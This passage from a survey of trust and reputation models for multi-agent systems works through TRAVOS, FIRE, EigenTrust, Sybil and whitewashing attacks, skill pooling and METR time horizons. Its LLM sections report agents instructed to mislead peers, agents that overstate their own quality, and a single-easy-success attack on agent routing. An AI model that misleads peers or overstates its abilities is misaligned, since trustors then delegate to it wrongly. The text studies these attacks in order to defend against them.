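When any reporters lied, TRAVOS's average error was never higher than the beta system's. TRAVOS's error fell as the consumer gained experience with the reporters, while the beta system's stayed the same because it does not learn about reporters. Both beat the benchmark when half the reporters lied. When all twenty lied, both did worse than the benchmark, TRAVOS by a smaller margin. The beta system did slightly better than TRAVOS when all the reporters were noisy and the consumer had fewer than ten dealings with each. Random errors cancel out on average, so discarding extreme reports works well in that case.

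A consumer needs time to learn which reporters are reliable. In a further test, half the reporters were liars. When the consumer had only ten past dealings with each reporter, adding reports to its own experience made its estimates temporarily less accurate. This did not happen with twenty dealings. TRAVOS also assumes that behaviour stays constant, so a reporter can build up a record of accuracy and then use it to get one valuable lie believed.

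### FIRE: combining four kinds of information

A newcomer has no history with reporters either. Huynh, Jennings and Shadbolt (2006), in *An integrated trust and reputation model for open multi-agent systems*, designed FIRE so that a trustor nearly always has something to go on. It draws on four sources:

- Direct experience, as ratings from −1 to +1 that the trustor gave after earlier dealings.
- Role rules, which the trustor's owner writes. For instance, a rule might say that ordinary sellers deliver slightly lower quality than they promise (an expected rating of −0.2), with a strength of only 0.3.
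- Witnesses, whom the trustor finds by asking a few acquaintances. An acquaintance that knows nothing about the trustee suggests others to ask, up to a fixed number of steps.
- References that the trustee collects from past partners and shows on request, with digital signatures to prevent tampering.

FIRE takes a weighted average of the ratings (or rules) from each source. Recent ratings count for more: the weight of a rating is e^(−age/λ), so with λ = 7.2 days a rating loses half its weight in five days. Each average also gets a reliability between 0 and 1, which rises with the total weight of the ratings and falls when they disagree. The overall trust value is then

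T = Σ W·ρ·T(source) / Σ W·ρ

where ρ is the source's reliability and W is the importance that the user gives to that source. Suppose a client is judging a bookseller and sets every W to 1:

| Source | Trust value | Reliability |
|---|---|---|
| Direct experience | +0.5 | 0.2 |
| Role rules | −0.2 | 0.1 |
| Witnesses | −0.4 | 0.6 |
| References | +0.9 | 0.5 |

The overall value is 0.29/1.4 = 0.21. Without the references it would be −0.18, so the client sees the bookseller as good rather than bad only because of references that the bookseller chose to show.

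Huynh and colleagues acknowledge that a rational trustee shows only its best references, and that these probably overstate its performance. The reliability formula makes this worse, because a trustee that succeeds half the time can show five perfect ratings, which agree completely and so receive no penalty for inconsistency.

References are nonetheless quick to obtain. In a simulated society of 100 providers and 500 consumers, consumers that relied on direct experience needed more than 100 interactions to do reasonably well. Even then, they gained less than consumers that used references gained after five interactions. But every agent in the simulation reported honestly, and this version of FIRE has no defence against false ratings.

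### EigenTrust: one score for everybody

Unlike TRAVOS and FIRE, which give each trustor its own view of a trustee, EigenTrust (Kamvar, Schlosser and Garcia-Molina, 2003) gives each agent in a file-sharing network a single score that everyone uses. Agent i first subtracts its unsatisfactory dealings with agent j from its satisfactory ones, and replaces a negative result with zero. It then divides this value by the sum of its values for all agents to get the share of its trust that it places in j. These shares form a matrix C, in which each row adds up to 1.

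The global scores come from applying this matrix again and again. In each round, every agent hands its current score to the others in proportion to its shares, so the opinions of highly rated agents count for more:

new t = Cᵀt

For example, take three agents that place their trust as follows:

| | in A | in B | in C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A's trust | 0 | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| B's trust | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
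| C's trust | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Each starts with a score of one third. In the first round, A receives half of B's score and all of C's, which makes 0.167 + 0.333 = 0.5. The scores then settle down:

| Round | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.333 |
| 1 | 0.500 | 0.250 | 0.250 |
| 2 | 0.375 | 0.375 | 0.250 |
| 3 | 0.438 | 0.281 | 0.281 |
| 4 | 0.422 | 0.328 | 0.250 |
| Limit | 0.421 | 0.316 | 0.263 |

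These scores rank the agents but do not estimate their ability. They always add up to 1, so A's 0.421 could belong to the best of three excellent agents or the best of three poor ones. Dividing by the total also removes the amount of evidence, so B's equal shares could reflect two good dealings with each agent or two hundred. EigenTrust also assumes that an agent that provides good files gives good ratings, whereas Jon in Wang and Singh's example could think well of a provider and still doubt its reports.

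### Fresh identities and multiple identities

All these methods attach a record to an identity, and in many open systems new identities are free. An agent with a bad record can therefore leave and return under another name, which is called whitewashing. In the beta model, a seller with the record ⟨2, 8⟩ has an estimate of 0.25 and can get back to 0.5 by rejoining. SPORAS, an earlier system that Huynh and colleagues review, removes the incentive by starting newcomers at the lowest possible reputation and never letting anyone fall below it. However, this makes honest newcomers look as bad as the worst cheat. EigenTrust gives newcomers a score of zero, so it sends roughly one download in ten to agents with no score to let them prove themselves.

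One party can also run many identities at once, which researchers call a Sybil attack. Suppose C in the three-agent example creates a fake agent, D, and C and D place all their trust in each other. A and B keep passing part of their scores to C and get nothing back, so eventually C and D hold the entire total.

EigenTrust's defence is to name some agents as trusted in advance and return a fixed fraction of the total score to them in every round. If A is the trusted agent and the fraction is 0.2, the honest scores are 0.49 for A, 0.29 for B and 0.22 for C. When C adds the fake identity D, the scores become 0.26 for A, 0.16 for B, 0.32 for C and 0.26 for D. The defence stops C from taking the whole score, but C still moves from last place to first with a single fake identity.

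Cheng and Friedman (2005), in *Sybilproof Reputation Mechanisms*, proved that a large class of reputation functions, the symmetric ones, cannot resist Sybil attacks unless they give every agent the same score. A reputation function is symmetric if its scores depend only on the pattern of who trusts whom, and not on the agents' names. In the proof, a low-ranked agent creates enough fake identities to build a complete copy of the network. A symmetric function must give the copy of the top-ranked agent the same score as the original, so the attacker controls an identity that ties for first place.

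An asymmetric function treats some agents differently from the start, for example by measuring trust outwards from the trustor. Cheng and Friedman show that some asymmetric functions resist the attack, including those that score each agent by the single strongest path of trust from the trustor. Extra identities then don't raise an agent's score unless the trustor already trusts one of them.

However, a trustor that judges reporters only by its own experience with them can still be misled by many fake identities. With five bins, TRAVOS gives a reporter the trustor has never dealt with an accuracy of 0.2, because the flat curve has a fifth of its area in each bin. If such a reporter claims a thousand failures and no successes, the shrinking steps reduce its report to about ⟨0.4, 1.1⟩. One such report does little harm, but fifty fake identities together contribute about ⟨20, 55⟩, which would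 lower the estimate of a trustor whose own record is ⟨3, 0⟩ from 0.80 to 0.30.

### Merging evidence among LLM agents

The same methods have reappeared in systems of LLM agents. *Towards Adaptive, Scalable, and Robust Coordination of LLM Agents* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes RAPS, in which agents pass messages to peers that have declared an interest in the subject. Each agent keeps three beta ratings for every peer: one for the peer's work as observed by the agent, one for the peer's honesty as a witness, and one for its overall reputation. All three ratings measure misbehaviour, so a higher rating means the peer is less trustworthy.

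When a message arrives, a language model acting as the agent's auditor judges whether the message is sound. The verdict updates the agent's first-hand rating of the sender and the sender's overall reputation. The agent may then ask witnesses for their first-hand ratings of the sender. It compares each rating with its current opinion by dividing the difference between the two means by their combined standard deviation. A witness whose rating differs too much fails the test.

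For example, suppose the agent's overall rating of a peer consists of 3 counts of bad behaviour and 9 of good, a mean of 0.25. One witness reports 3 bad and 7 good, which is 0.27 standard deviations from the agent's rating. Another reports 8 bad and 2 good, which is 3.2 standard deviations away. With a tolerance of 2 standard deviations, the agent accepts the first report and rejects the second. It then multiplies the accepted counts by a small factor, such as 0.1, and adds them to its own, which become 3.3 bad and 9.7 good.

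An honest witness can disagree, so this test could reject the first witness to notice that a peer has turned bad. The published rules also admit any witness whose trust rating is above a threshold, but a high rating here means the witness has often failed the test, so the inequality should be reversed. Witnesses send their whole record each time, so repeated requests add the old observations again.

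Li and colleagues tested RAPS on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions on many subjects. They instructed some of the agents to mislead the rest. The table gives the percentage of correct answers:

| Honest and misleading agents | RAPS | RAPS without reputation |
|---|---|---|
| 5 and 0 | 88.2 | 86.9 |
| 4 and 1 | 87.6 | 83.7 |
| 3 and 2 | 84.3 | 69.3 |
| 2 and 3 | 83.0 | 33.3 |
| 5 and 5 | 86.3 | 53.6 |

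With three misleading agents out of five, the best competing method scored 32.0. A filter that trusts the majority would have accepted the misleading agents' answers. The comparison removes the whole reputation layer at once, so we cannot tell how much of the benefit came from witnesses and how much from the auditor. Much of it probably came from the auditor, since a model working alone answered 81.7% of these questions correctly and could recognise many wrong answers. Trustors often delegate because they cannot do the task themselves, in which case they may also be unable to check the result.

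### When trustees describe themselves

A trustor can avoid witnesses altogether by asking candidates how good they are. Many systems of LLM agents work this way, with each agent publishing a description of its skills. Prakash (2026), in *The Provenance Paradox in Multi-Agent LLM Routing*, tested what happens when some of these descriptions are false. The simulation had ten agents with true quality between 0.45 and 0.95. Seven reported their quality almost exactly, and three overstated it by 0.35 to 0.45, enough to put their claims at the top. Prakash compared three ways of assigning 100 tasks:

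| Method of choosing | Average quality of the work |
|---|---|
| Highest self-claimed quality | 0.55 |
| At random | 0.68 |
| Highest attested quality | 0.95 |

Choosing by self-claimed quality always selected one of the three agents that exaggerated. Prakash calls this result the provenance paradox, though it is less strange than the name suggests. A trustor that always picks the agent that claims the highest quality does worse than chance whenever that agent is worse than average, which is not always the case. Choosing by self-claims did worse than random choice in only ten of 36 variations on the simulation, mostly when at least 30% of the agents exaggerated by a wide margin.

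A small test with real models gave a similar result. Prakash used Claude Sonnet, Claude Haiku, and a copy of Haiku instructed to answer in one or two sentences. The restricted copy claimed the highest quality. Sonnet judged the answers to ten reasoning tasks. Choosing a model by its claimed quality scored 8.90 out of 10, while choosing at random scored 9.30. Choosing by attested quality always selected Sonnet and also scored 9.30, no better than random choice, even though Sonnet was judging its own answers.

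The remedy is to label every claim with its origin. Prakash distinguishes an agent's claims about itself, the system's measurements from recent use, verification by a trusted third party, and results from outside benchmarks. A trustor can then ignore the agent's claims about itself or give them less weight. Accurate attestation is hard to achieve, but the simulation assumes it by using the true scores as the attested ones. Real attestation needs a competent and honest issuer, tests that resemble the task, and new tests when the agent changes. Prakash leaves the infrastructure for this to future work.

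### Can language models predict their own success?

An agent can honestly claim it will complete a task and still be wrong, because it may misjudge its own ability. Researchers can measure how well an LLM agent knows its ability by asking the model how likely it is to succeed at each task and then letting it try. Calibration is whether the stated probabilities match the actual success rate. Discrimination is whether the model gives higher probabilities to the tasks it will complete than to those it will fail. The usual measure of discrimination is AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen success received a higher probability than a randomly chosen failure. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

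Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, asked models to predict their success on 1,140 Python programming tasks before attempting them. Every model was overconfident, though most were better than chance at distinguishing tasks they would complete from tasks they would fail. Newer and larger models generally didn't predict their success any better, except in the Claude family, where they were both less overconfident and better at distinguishing the tasks.

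They then offered models a series of nine contracts. A model that accepted a contract won a dollar if it completed the task and lost a dollar if it failed. The experimenters chose tasks so that each model would succeed at half of them. A model that accepted or declined every contract would therefore earn nothing on average, while one that knew exactly which tasks it could complete would average 50 cents per contract. The models' decisions were roughly rational given the probabilities of success they stated, but those probabilities were too high. Some models, including the Claude Sonnet models and GPT-4.5, earned much more as they saw their own failures, mainly because they declined more contracts. They hardly improved at telling which tasks they could complete.

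Longer tasks are harder to predict. Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, used 100 software tasks that each required changes to several files. An agent built on the same model as the one doing the work estimated its chance of success before the work, during it and after it. In one version of the final check, the instructions told the agent to look for bugs first:

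| | GPT-5.2-Codex | Gemini 3 Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actual success rate | 35% | 22% | 27% |
| Average prediction after the work | 73% | 77% | 61% |
| AUROC before the work | 0.62 | 0.53 | 0.64 |
| AUROC after the work | 0.58 | 0.51 | 0.55 |
| AUROC after looking for bugs | 0.55 | 0.57 | 0.64 |

A trustor with the threshold of 0.55 from Castelfranchi and Falcone's example would have relied on all three models, and each would have failed it most of the time. The models were slightly better at telling successes from failures before starting the work than after seeing it finished, although with 100 tasks the differences were not statistically significant. Kaddour and colleagues suggest that a plausible-looking solution reassures the reviewer. Looking for bugs reduced overconfidence by up to 15 percentage points.

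Asking several models does not solve the problem either, because several reports containing the same mistake are worth little more than one. In 87% of cases, all three models made the same prediction before the work began about whether the task would succeed, but only 13% of these shared predictions were right.

Other experiments had similar results. In *From Language to Action* (2026), language models controlled a simulated robot, and every model that failed a run sometimes believed it had succeeded. DeepSeek V3.1 believed this in every run. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) had small Qwen2.5 models attempt simulated household tasks several times each. The models' early confidence distinguished easy tasks from hard ones well, with an AUROC of about 0.83. It was much worse at predicting which attempts at the same task would succeed, with AUROCs from 0.46 to 0.61. Over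 a whole attempt, the number of steps taken predicted failure better than the model's stated confidence did. These models are all older than the best ones of late 2026, and self-knowledge may have improved since.

A trustor can correct for steady overconfidence by treating the trustee's claims as TRAVOS treats reports, recording how often the trustee succeeds after each level of claimed confidence. When Kaddour and colleagues rescaled GPT-5.2-Codex's predictions to fit its results, the calibration error fell from 0.42 to 0.01. But rescaling cannot improve discrimination, which is how well the predictions separate successes from failures. The AUROC was only 0.58, so nearly all the corrected claims would be close to 35%, which the trustor could have learned from the success rate alone.

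The correction may also fail on other tasks. *Predicting Language Models' Success at Zero-Shot Probabilistic Prediction* (2025) tested models on many prediction tasks and found their ratings of their own skill comparatively unreliable. The models' performance varied widely even between tasks that used the same dataset, and expertise in the subject did not explain the differences.

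## Judging an agent on kinds of task it has rarely done

Most trustees have done some kinds of task more often than others. A service in the rare-media repository might have handled hundreds of orders for books but only two for recordings, and a client who wants a recording has to decide how much weight to give the book orders. A single overall score, such as EigenTrust's, hides specialisation, so a service that is excellent with books but hopeless with recordings looks good at both. Keeping a separate score for each skill avoids that problem, but the score for recordings is then based on only two orders.

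### Pooling evidence across skills

Xia and Wang (2026), in *When Should Agent Trust Be Conditional?*, study a compromise between the two, in which evidence about other skills counts but at a reduced weight. Suppose agent i has attempted n(i, j) tasks that need skill j, with an average result o(i, j) between 0 and 1. Its pooled score for skill k is

τ(i, k) = Σⱼ W(k, j) · n(i, j) · o(i, j) / Σⱼ W(k, j) · n(i, j)

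The sums run over all the skills. W(k, j) is the weight that one observation of skill j gets when the trustor is judging skill k, and an observation of skill k itself always has weight 1. Together these weights form the coupling matrix. Familiar ways of scoring an agent differ only in the matrix:

- Separate scores set every weight between different skills to 0, which leaves τ(i, k) = o(i, k).
- A global score sets every weight to 1, so the agent gets the average of everything it has done, whatever the task.
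- Partial pooling uses a number β between 0 and 1 for skills that belong to the same related group, and 0 for all others.
- Adaptive pooling takes the weights from the data. It multiplies β by the correlation between two skills across all the agents, and uses 0 if the correlation is negative.

For example, a client wants a recording and is choosing between two sellers. Seller A has delivered 18 of 20 books and 1 of 2 recordings. Seller B has delivered 10 of 20 books and 2 of 2 recordings. With β = 0.1, ten book orders count as much as one recording order, so A's score for recordings is (1 + 0.1 × 18)/(2 + 0.1 × 20) = 2.8/4 = 0.70.

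| β | A's score for recordings | B's score for recordings | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (separate scores) | 0.50 | 1.00 | B |
| 0.1 | 0.70 | 0.75 | B |
| 0.2 | 0.77 | 0.67 | A |
| 1 (global score) | 0.86 | 0.55 | A |

The choice switches at β = 0.125. For books, the client would choose A at any value of β, because twenty direct observations outweigh two from the other skill.

So the client's decision depends on how well a seller's record with books predicts its handling of recordings. Four recording orders are too few to determine this, but the records of other sellers might be enough. If sellers that do well with books usually do well with recordings too, a larger β makes sense, which is the idea behind adaptive pooling.

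### When pooling helps

Xia and Wang first tested the methods in a simulation with 12 agents and 4 skills, arranged in two blocks of related skills. They had set each agent's true ability, so they could measure regret. Regret is the best agent's ability at a skill minus that of the agent the method chose, averaged over the skills. They ran 500 trials for each setting.

When the agents differed widely and had attempted each skill only once, partial pooling had a regret of 0.107, compared with 0.176 for separate scores. The gap closed as the agents built up longer records, because separate scores became accurate on their own. A global score was good enough when the agents were similar.

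In one series of trials, light coupling (β = 0.1) cut regret from 0.160 with no pooling to 0.109, and larger values of β reduced it little further. The skills also have to be related for pooling to help. When they were uncorrelated, partial pooling with a fixed β did slightly worse than the best alternative, by 0.018, because it mixed in irrelevant evidence. Adaptive pooling never did worse, because its weights shrank towards zero.

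Pooling is therefore worth the effort when agents differ a lot, each has a short record in the skill that matters, and the trustor also has their records in related skills.

To see whether real agents meet these conditions, Xia and Wang turned to published results from AppWorld, a benchmark in which LLM agents carry out tasks in simulated apps. Each of the 14 agents combined one of four language models with one of four scaffolds (the software that prompts the model and runs its actions). All of them had attempted the same 168 tasks, which makes 2,352 episodes. Xia and Wang sorted the tasks into seven skills by the main app involved, such as phone, payments or music, and compared three ways of choosing an agent:

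| Choice | Average score | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| Best agent overall | 0.743 | 48.8% |
| Best agent for each skill | 0.784 | 54.2% |
| Best agent for each task | 0.933 | 79.8% |

Choosing by skill raised the average score by 0.041. The best agent varied by skill. GPT-4 Turbo with one scaffold was best at phone tasks, and GPT-4o with another was best at payments. But the agents were fairly similar overall, and an agent that did well at one skill tended to do well at the rest (the average correlation was 0.79). Each agent also had about 24 attempts per skill, so pooling could add little. Xia and Wang expect larger gains in open marketplaces, where agents may be more specialised and have shorter records.

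Even the gain of 0.041 is probably too high, because the best agents were chosen and scored on the same episodes. With 24 tasks, a success rate near one half has a standard error of about 10 percentage points, so picking the best of 14 agents this way would show some gain even if none of them were specialised. The comparison also measures only the value of knowing the best agent for each skill, and does not test whether pooling would help a trustor find that agent.

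Results on other sets of AppWorld tasks raise the same doubt:

| Tasks | Attempts per agent and skill | Correlation between skills | Gain from choosing by skill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard set | 24.0 | 0.79 | 0.041 |
| Difficulty 1 only | 11.4 | 0.56 | 0.063 |
| Difficulty 2 only | 12.0 | 0.62 | 0.089 |
| Difficulty 3 only | 9.0 | 0.68 | 0.059 |
| Harder set | 47.5 | 0.82 | 0.010 |

Xia and Wang attribute the differences to correlation between skills, arguing that a trustor gains more by choosing an agent separately for each skill when the skills are less correlated. They may be right, but luck could also explain the differences. The gain is largest where the records are shortest, as it would be if it came from luck, and noise in short records also lowers the measured correlation. Choosing the agents on half of the episodes and scoring them on the other half would help to separate the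 two explanations.

### How one easy success can win a hard task

The pooled score has a serious flaw. If an agent has never attempted skill k and all its evidence comes from one related skill j, the formula becomes

τ(i, k) = β · n(i, j) · o(i, j) / (β · n(i, j)) = o(i, j)

β and the number of attempts cancel. Suppose a third seller, C, has delivered one book and never handled a recording. Its score for recordings is 1.00, ahead of A at 0.70 and B at 0.75. Lowering β makes no difference unless it reaches zero.

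Xia and Wang tested this attack on the AppWorld data, with note-taking as the easy skill and phone tasks as the target. The two skills had a correlation of 0.86, and choosing by skill was worth 0.19 on this pair, so a sensible trustor would have wanted to pool evidence from both. They added an agent with a perfect record in note-taking and no ability at phone tasks. The agent was chosen for the phone tasks, and regret rose from 0 to 0.94. A single note-taking task raised regret as much as 24 did, and spreading the 24 over several identities worked just as well.

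The attack also corrupted the check of whether choosing agents by skill was worthwhile. The attacker's perfect record made it look like the best agent overall, and the apparent benefit of choosing by skill fell from +0.19 to −0.06. A trustor that relied on this figure would have gone back to a global score and picked the attacker for everything.

Several obvious defences failed. Adaptive pooling gave the attacker's evidence a high weight because the two skills are correlated among honest agents. Capping the contribution from other skills also failed, and limiting how many easy tasks an agent can accumulate is useless when one is enough. Having a third party verify the record would not help either, because the agent did complete the note-taking task.

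The defence that worked was a rule against pooling for any agent with no direct attempt at the target skill, which brought regret back to 0. An attacker can get round the rule by failing one phone task, but the failure counts against it. In the test, an attacker with one failure needed 64 note-taking successes to win the phone tasks again. With two failures, 64 successes were not enough, though the formula gives 128 successes with two failures the same score as 64 with one. Xia and Wang call this requirement steep. It may not be for an automated agent that can complete easy tasks with little effort, and the attacker has no reason to fail more than once.

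The rule also disadvantages honest newcomers. Suppose a seller D has delivered 95 of 100 books and is about to start selling recordings. The rule ignores its record with books until D has direct evidence with recordings. A client that always picks the highest score will never order a recording from D, so D never gets that evidence. Yet if someone orders one and D fails to deliver it, D's score becomes 9.5/11 = 0.86, higher than A's or B's, so D would be better off failing a task than not attempting it. The rule also prevents pooling when a trustor needs it most, which is when there is no direct evidence. Someone has to take a chance on the first order, and some contracts encourage this.

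The underlying trouble is that the pooled score is a bare ratio and ignores how much evidence there is. The beta model's imaginary success and failure would correct this. With β = 0.1, the four sellers' estimates for recordings would be:

| Seller | Books | Recordings | Pooled score | With one imaginary success and failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 18 of 20 | 1 of 2 | 0.70 | 0.63 |
| B | 10 of 20 | 2 of 2 | 0.75 | 0.67 |
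| C | 1 of 1 | none | 1.00 | 0.52 |
| D | 95 of 100 | none | 0.95 | 0.88 |

D now ranks first and C last. C would need eleven flawless book orders to overtake B, so limiting easy evidence would again have some effect. Xia and Wang did not test this correction as a defence, and it would not stop a patient attacker. If a failed order would do serious harm, the client should still insist on direct evidence.

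All of this assumes that a program can check whether each task succeeded. For translations, summaries and other work that people judge by opinion, an agent's record consists of ratings, and the trustor must also decide which raters to believe.

### Judging newcomers by visible features

A newcomer with no record in any skill gives the trustor no evidence to pool, but it may still resemble agents the trustor already knows. In *Stereotypical Trust and Bias in Dynamic Multiagent Systems*, Burnett, Norman and Sycara (2013) have trustors learn stereotypes that link the visible features of past partners to how those partners behaved. The trustor then applies these stereotypes to unknown agents and can also share them with others, producing what Burnett et al. call stereotypical reputation.

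A stereotype fits easily into the beta model as a replacement for the two imaginary outcomes. Suppose a client has found that sellers with a physical shop deliver 90% of orders. It can start a new seller of this kind with 1.8 imaginary successes and 0.2 failures instead of one of each:

| | No orders yet | After 1 failure | After 2 failures | After 8 failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With the stereotype | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.45 | 0.18 |
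| Without it | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.25 | 0.10 |

The stereotype matters a lot for the first order but much less after a few more. It helps most when, as Burnett and colleagues put it, direct experience and reports are lacking or limited.

A mistaken stereotype can take a long time to correct, however, because clients who stop ordering from sellers without a shop will not find out when those sellers improve. If clients share their stereotypes, the error could spread to others who have never dealt with such a seller. Burnett and colleagues also use stereotypes to detect biases in the opinions that agents receive. For instance, if a witness gives every seller from one region a low rating, the ratings might reflect the witness's prejudice more than the sellers' performance.

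Stereotypes predict behaviour directly from features. *From Manifesta to Krypta* (Falcone, Piunti and colleagues, 2011) adds a step in which the trustor first estimates an agent's hidden qualities (krypta) from its observable signs (manifesta). Both terms come from earlier work by Bacharach and Gambetta. The trustor uses the signs to place the agent in a category, which gives a range for each hidden quality. The trustor can then compare those ranges with what the task requires.

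Their example is medical. A dental operation requires the following abilities, on a scale from 0 to 100:

| Ability | Required | Low-grade dentist | High-grade dentist | High-grade surgeon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manual skill | 80 | 40–60 | 80–100 | 85–100 |
| Dentistry | 99 | 99–100 | 99–100 | not listed |
| Expertise | 80 | 40–90 | 80–100 | 80–100 |
| Problem solving | 80 | 60–80 | 80–100 | 90–100 |

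A good dentist meets every requirement, and a good surgeon meets all of them except dentistry. A patient who cannot find a good dentist therefore has some basis for comparing the surgeon with a poor dentist, which job titles alone would not provide.

Categories also cover dispositions, which have more to do with willingness than ability. The dental operation requires 90 each in availability, caution and attention. None of the six dispositional categories meets all three requirements. Careful agents reach only 60 for availability, and available agents reach only 70 for caution, so the trustor has to compromise. Falcone and colleagues use a fuzzy cognitive map, a network whose weighted links show how strongly each factor raises or lowers another, to combine the match between agent and task with past experience and outside conditions.

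They then simulated trustors that used different strategies to delegate tasks to possibly unknown agents, and concluded that reasoning about categories is useful in open systems. In the simulation, visible signs were always a truthful, if approximate, guide to hidden qualities. In an open market, however, a bad seller can copy a good seller's description in seconds. The result therefore supports using signs that are hard to fake, such as a licence the client can check with the issuer.

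A trustor also needs to know which categories suit which tasks. In the medical example, the designers supplied this knowledge. In *Facing Openness with Socio Cognitive Trust and Categories*, Venanzi, Piunti and colleagues let trustors learn it from experience. This helps in domains where nobody can write down the requirements in advance, but the first clients have to learn from their own failed orders.

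### Task difficulty and time horizons

Two tasks can require the same skill and still differ greatly in difficulty. A trustor can allow for this by modelling an agent's chance of success as a curve that falls as tasks get harder. METR, a research non-profit, does this for LLM agents, mostly on software tasks, and measures a task's difficulty by how long a skilled person takes to complete it.

Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, set out the standard form of the curve. If p is the agent's chance of completing a task that takes a person time t, then

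log(p/(1 − p)) = a − b · log₂(t)

Here a is higher for more capable agents, and b sets how steeply success falls each time the task doubles in length. The agent's 50% time horizon, h, is the task length at which p is one half. At that length the left side of the equation is zero, so h = 2^(a/b). The right side can therefore be written as b · log₂(h/t).

Take an agent with a horizon of two hours and a slope b of 0.7:

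| Time a person needs | 30 minutes | 1 hour | 2 hours | 4 hours | 8 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's chance of success | 0.80 | 0.67 | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.20 |

A trustor with Falcone and Castelfranchi's threshold of 0.55 would give this agent tasks of up to about 98 minutes, and one that wanted an 80% chance of success would give it tasks of up to half an hour. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives 50% and 80% horizons, but not the 99% horizons that would be most useful to trustors with critical tasks. Measuring those accurately would take many more tasks, and very short ones.

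Horizons have grown quickly. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, Ziegler and colleagues, 2025) put the 50% horizon of OpenAI's o3 at about 110 minutes. In May 2026, METR warned that its tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. That November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues published an update with much longer tasks, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026). *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that some capabilities were still growing exponentially, and that horizons had doubled every four months in the original results. At that rate they grow eightfold in a year, so a year-old measurement is a poor guide to the current ability of an agent whose owner keeps upgrading its model.

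The curve also implies that success on an easy task is weak evidence of ability on harder ones. Suppose a trustor is unsure whether an agent's horizon is 30 minutes or two hours, and b is 0.7 as before. The agent would almost certainly complete a one-minute task with either horizon (0.97 against 0.99), so a success hardly favours the longer one. On a four-hour task the chances are 0.11 and 0.33, so a success favours the longer horizon by three to one. About 47 successes on one-minute tasks would provide as much evidence. If the trustor counts evidence this way, an agent cannot easily build a reputation for hard tasks by completing easy ones.

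A trustor can also learn more from a short record if it uses the same slope for every agent, because it then has only one number to estimate for a newcomer. When Nguyen and Fithian reanalysed METR's results for 26 AI models on 228 tasks, a shared slope predicted held-out results better than separate slopes did on 11 of 12 measures.

Still, an agent that succeeds half the time on tasks of a given length may succeed reliably on some of them and fail reliably on others. GPT-5 had a 50% horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. METR reports that on tasks of between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If each attempt had an independent one-half chance of success, three tries at a task would give a success rate of 88%. But because GPT-5 always failed on about a third of these tasks, more tries could not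 raise its success rate much above 67%. A trustor would gain more by finding out which third its task belongs to than by allowing more tries.

The time a person needs is also an imperfect measure of difficulty for an AI model. Nguyen and Fithian replaced the straight line in log₂(t) with a flexible curve and found that difficulty hardly rose between tasks that take a person 2 minutes and those that take 30. Raising the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

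The human times are also uncertain. METR usually pays several professionals to attempt each task and takes the geometric mean of their successful times, but it had to use an expert's estimate for 29% of the 228 tasks. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, the pseudonymous blogger ErnestScribbler (2026) found that accounting for failed human attempts raises the horizons by 28% to 47%. A systematic error in the human times as large as the typical difference between people would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The doubling time never changed by more than 10%, which is reassuring for forecasts of progress, but a trustor assigning a particular task needs the horizon itself. Comparisons between agents should be more reliable, since an error in the human times affects every agent's horizon.

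A horizon also applies only to the kind of task that produced it. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) extended the method to areas such as self-driving and computer use, and found similar exponential growth but different horizons. The November 2026 update included tasks that call for judgement, and Newsroom America reports that models did worse on them. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff found none of the designs useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

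Even within software, METR's main tasks are self-contained and come with clear instructions. The people who set the completion times were new to the project, much like a new employee or a freelancer. A job that takes a program's longtime maintainer two hours might take a newcomer two days, and the newcomer's time is the one to look up on the curve.

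## Estimating whether a group can complete a task

To judge whether a group will complete a task, a trustor needs a good estimate for each member and must also know how the task combines the members' work and whether the members tend to fail together.

### Why individual scores are not enough

Suppose three agents each succeed at their assigned work 90% of the time, and their failures are independent. If each does one part of a job that needs all three parts, the group succeeds 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 72.9% of the time. If each attempts the whole job and only one has to succeed, the group fails only when all three fail, so it succeeds 99.9% of the time.

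Real failures are seldom independent. The table shows how far the group's success rate can move if each member still succeeds 90% of the time but the failures coincide more or less often:

| The job needs | Independent failures | Lowest possible | Highest possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three members | 72.9% | 70% | 90% |
| At least two | 97.2% | 85% | 100% |
| Any one | 99.9% | 90% | 100% |

When members tend to fail at the same time, a group is more likely to complete a job that needs all of them, but less likely to complete one that needs only one of them. For example, the three agents might share a supplier that is open 95% of the time, and otherwise fail independently often enough to bring each one's success rate down to 90%. The group then completes a job that needs all three 80.8% of the time. But if any one agent is enough, the group's success rate drops from 99.9% to 95.0%. The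 members' separate success rates don't show whether their failures coincide.

Services 2 and 3 in the rare-media repository fall outside these ranges. Suppose each delivers a copy 90% of the time when a client orders from it alone. If their successes were independent, the pair would have an 81% chance of delivering two copies, and the bottom of the range would be 80%. The actual chance is zero because both sell the same book, and one sale uses up the other's stock. The ranges hold only if a member's chance of success stays the same when the others act. Services 1 and 2 could have the same individual scores and still deliver two copies while service 3 is trading, so a formula that uses only individual scores cannot distinguish the two pairs.

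Shared weaknesses also matter when agents vote on an answer. Three agents that are each right 80% of the time but always agree are right 80% of the time as a group, while three that are each right 75% of the time and err independently reach a correct majority 84% of the time. *Multi-Agent Team Formation* gives conditions under which a diverse team of weak agents beats a uniform team of strong ones.

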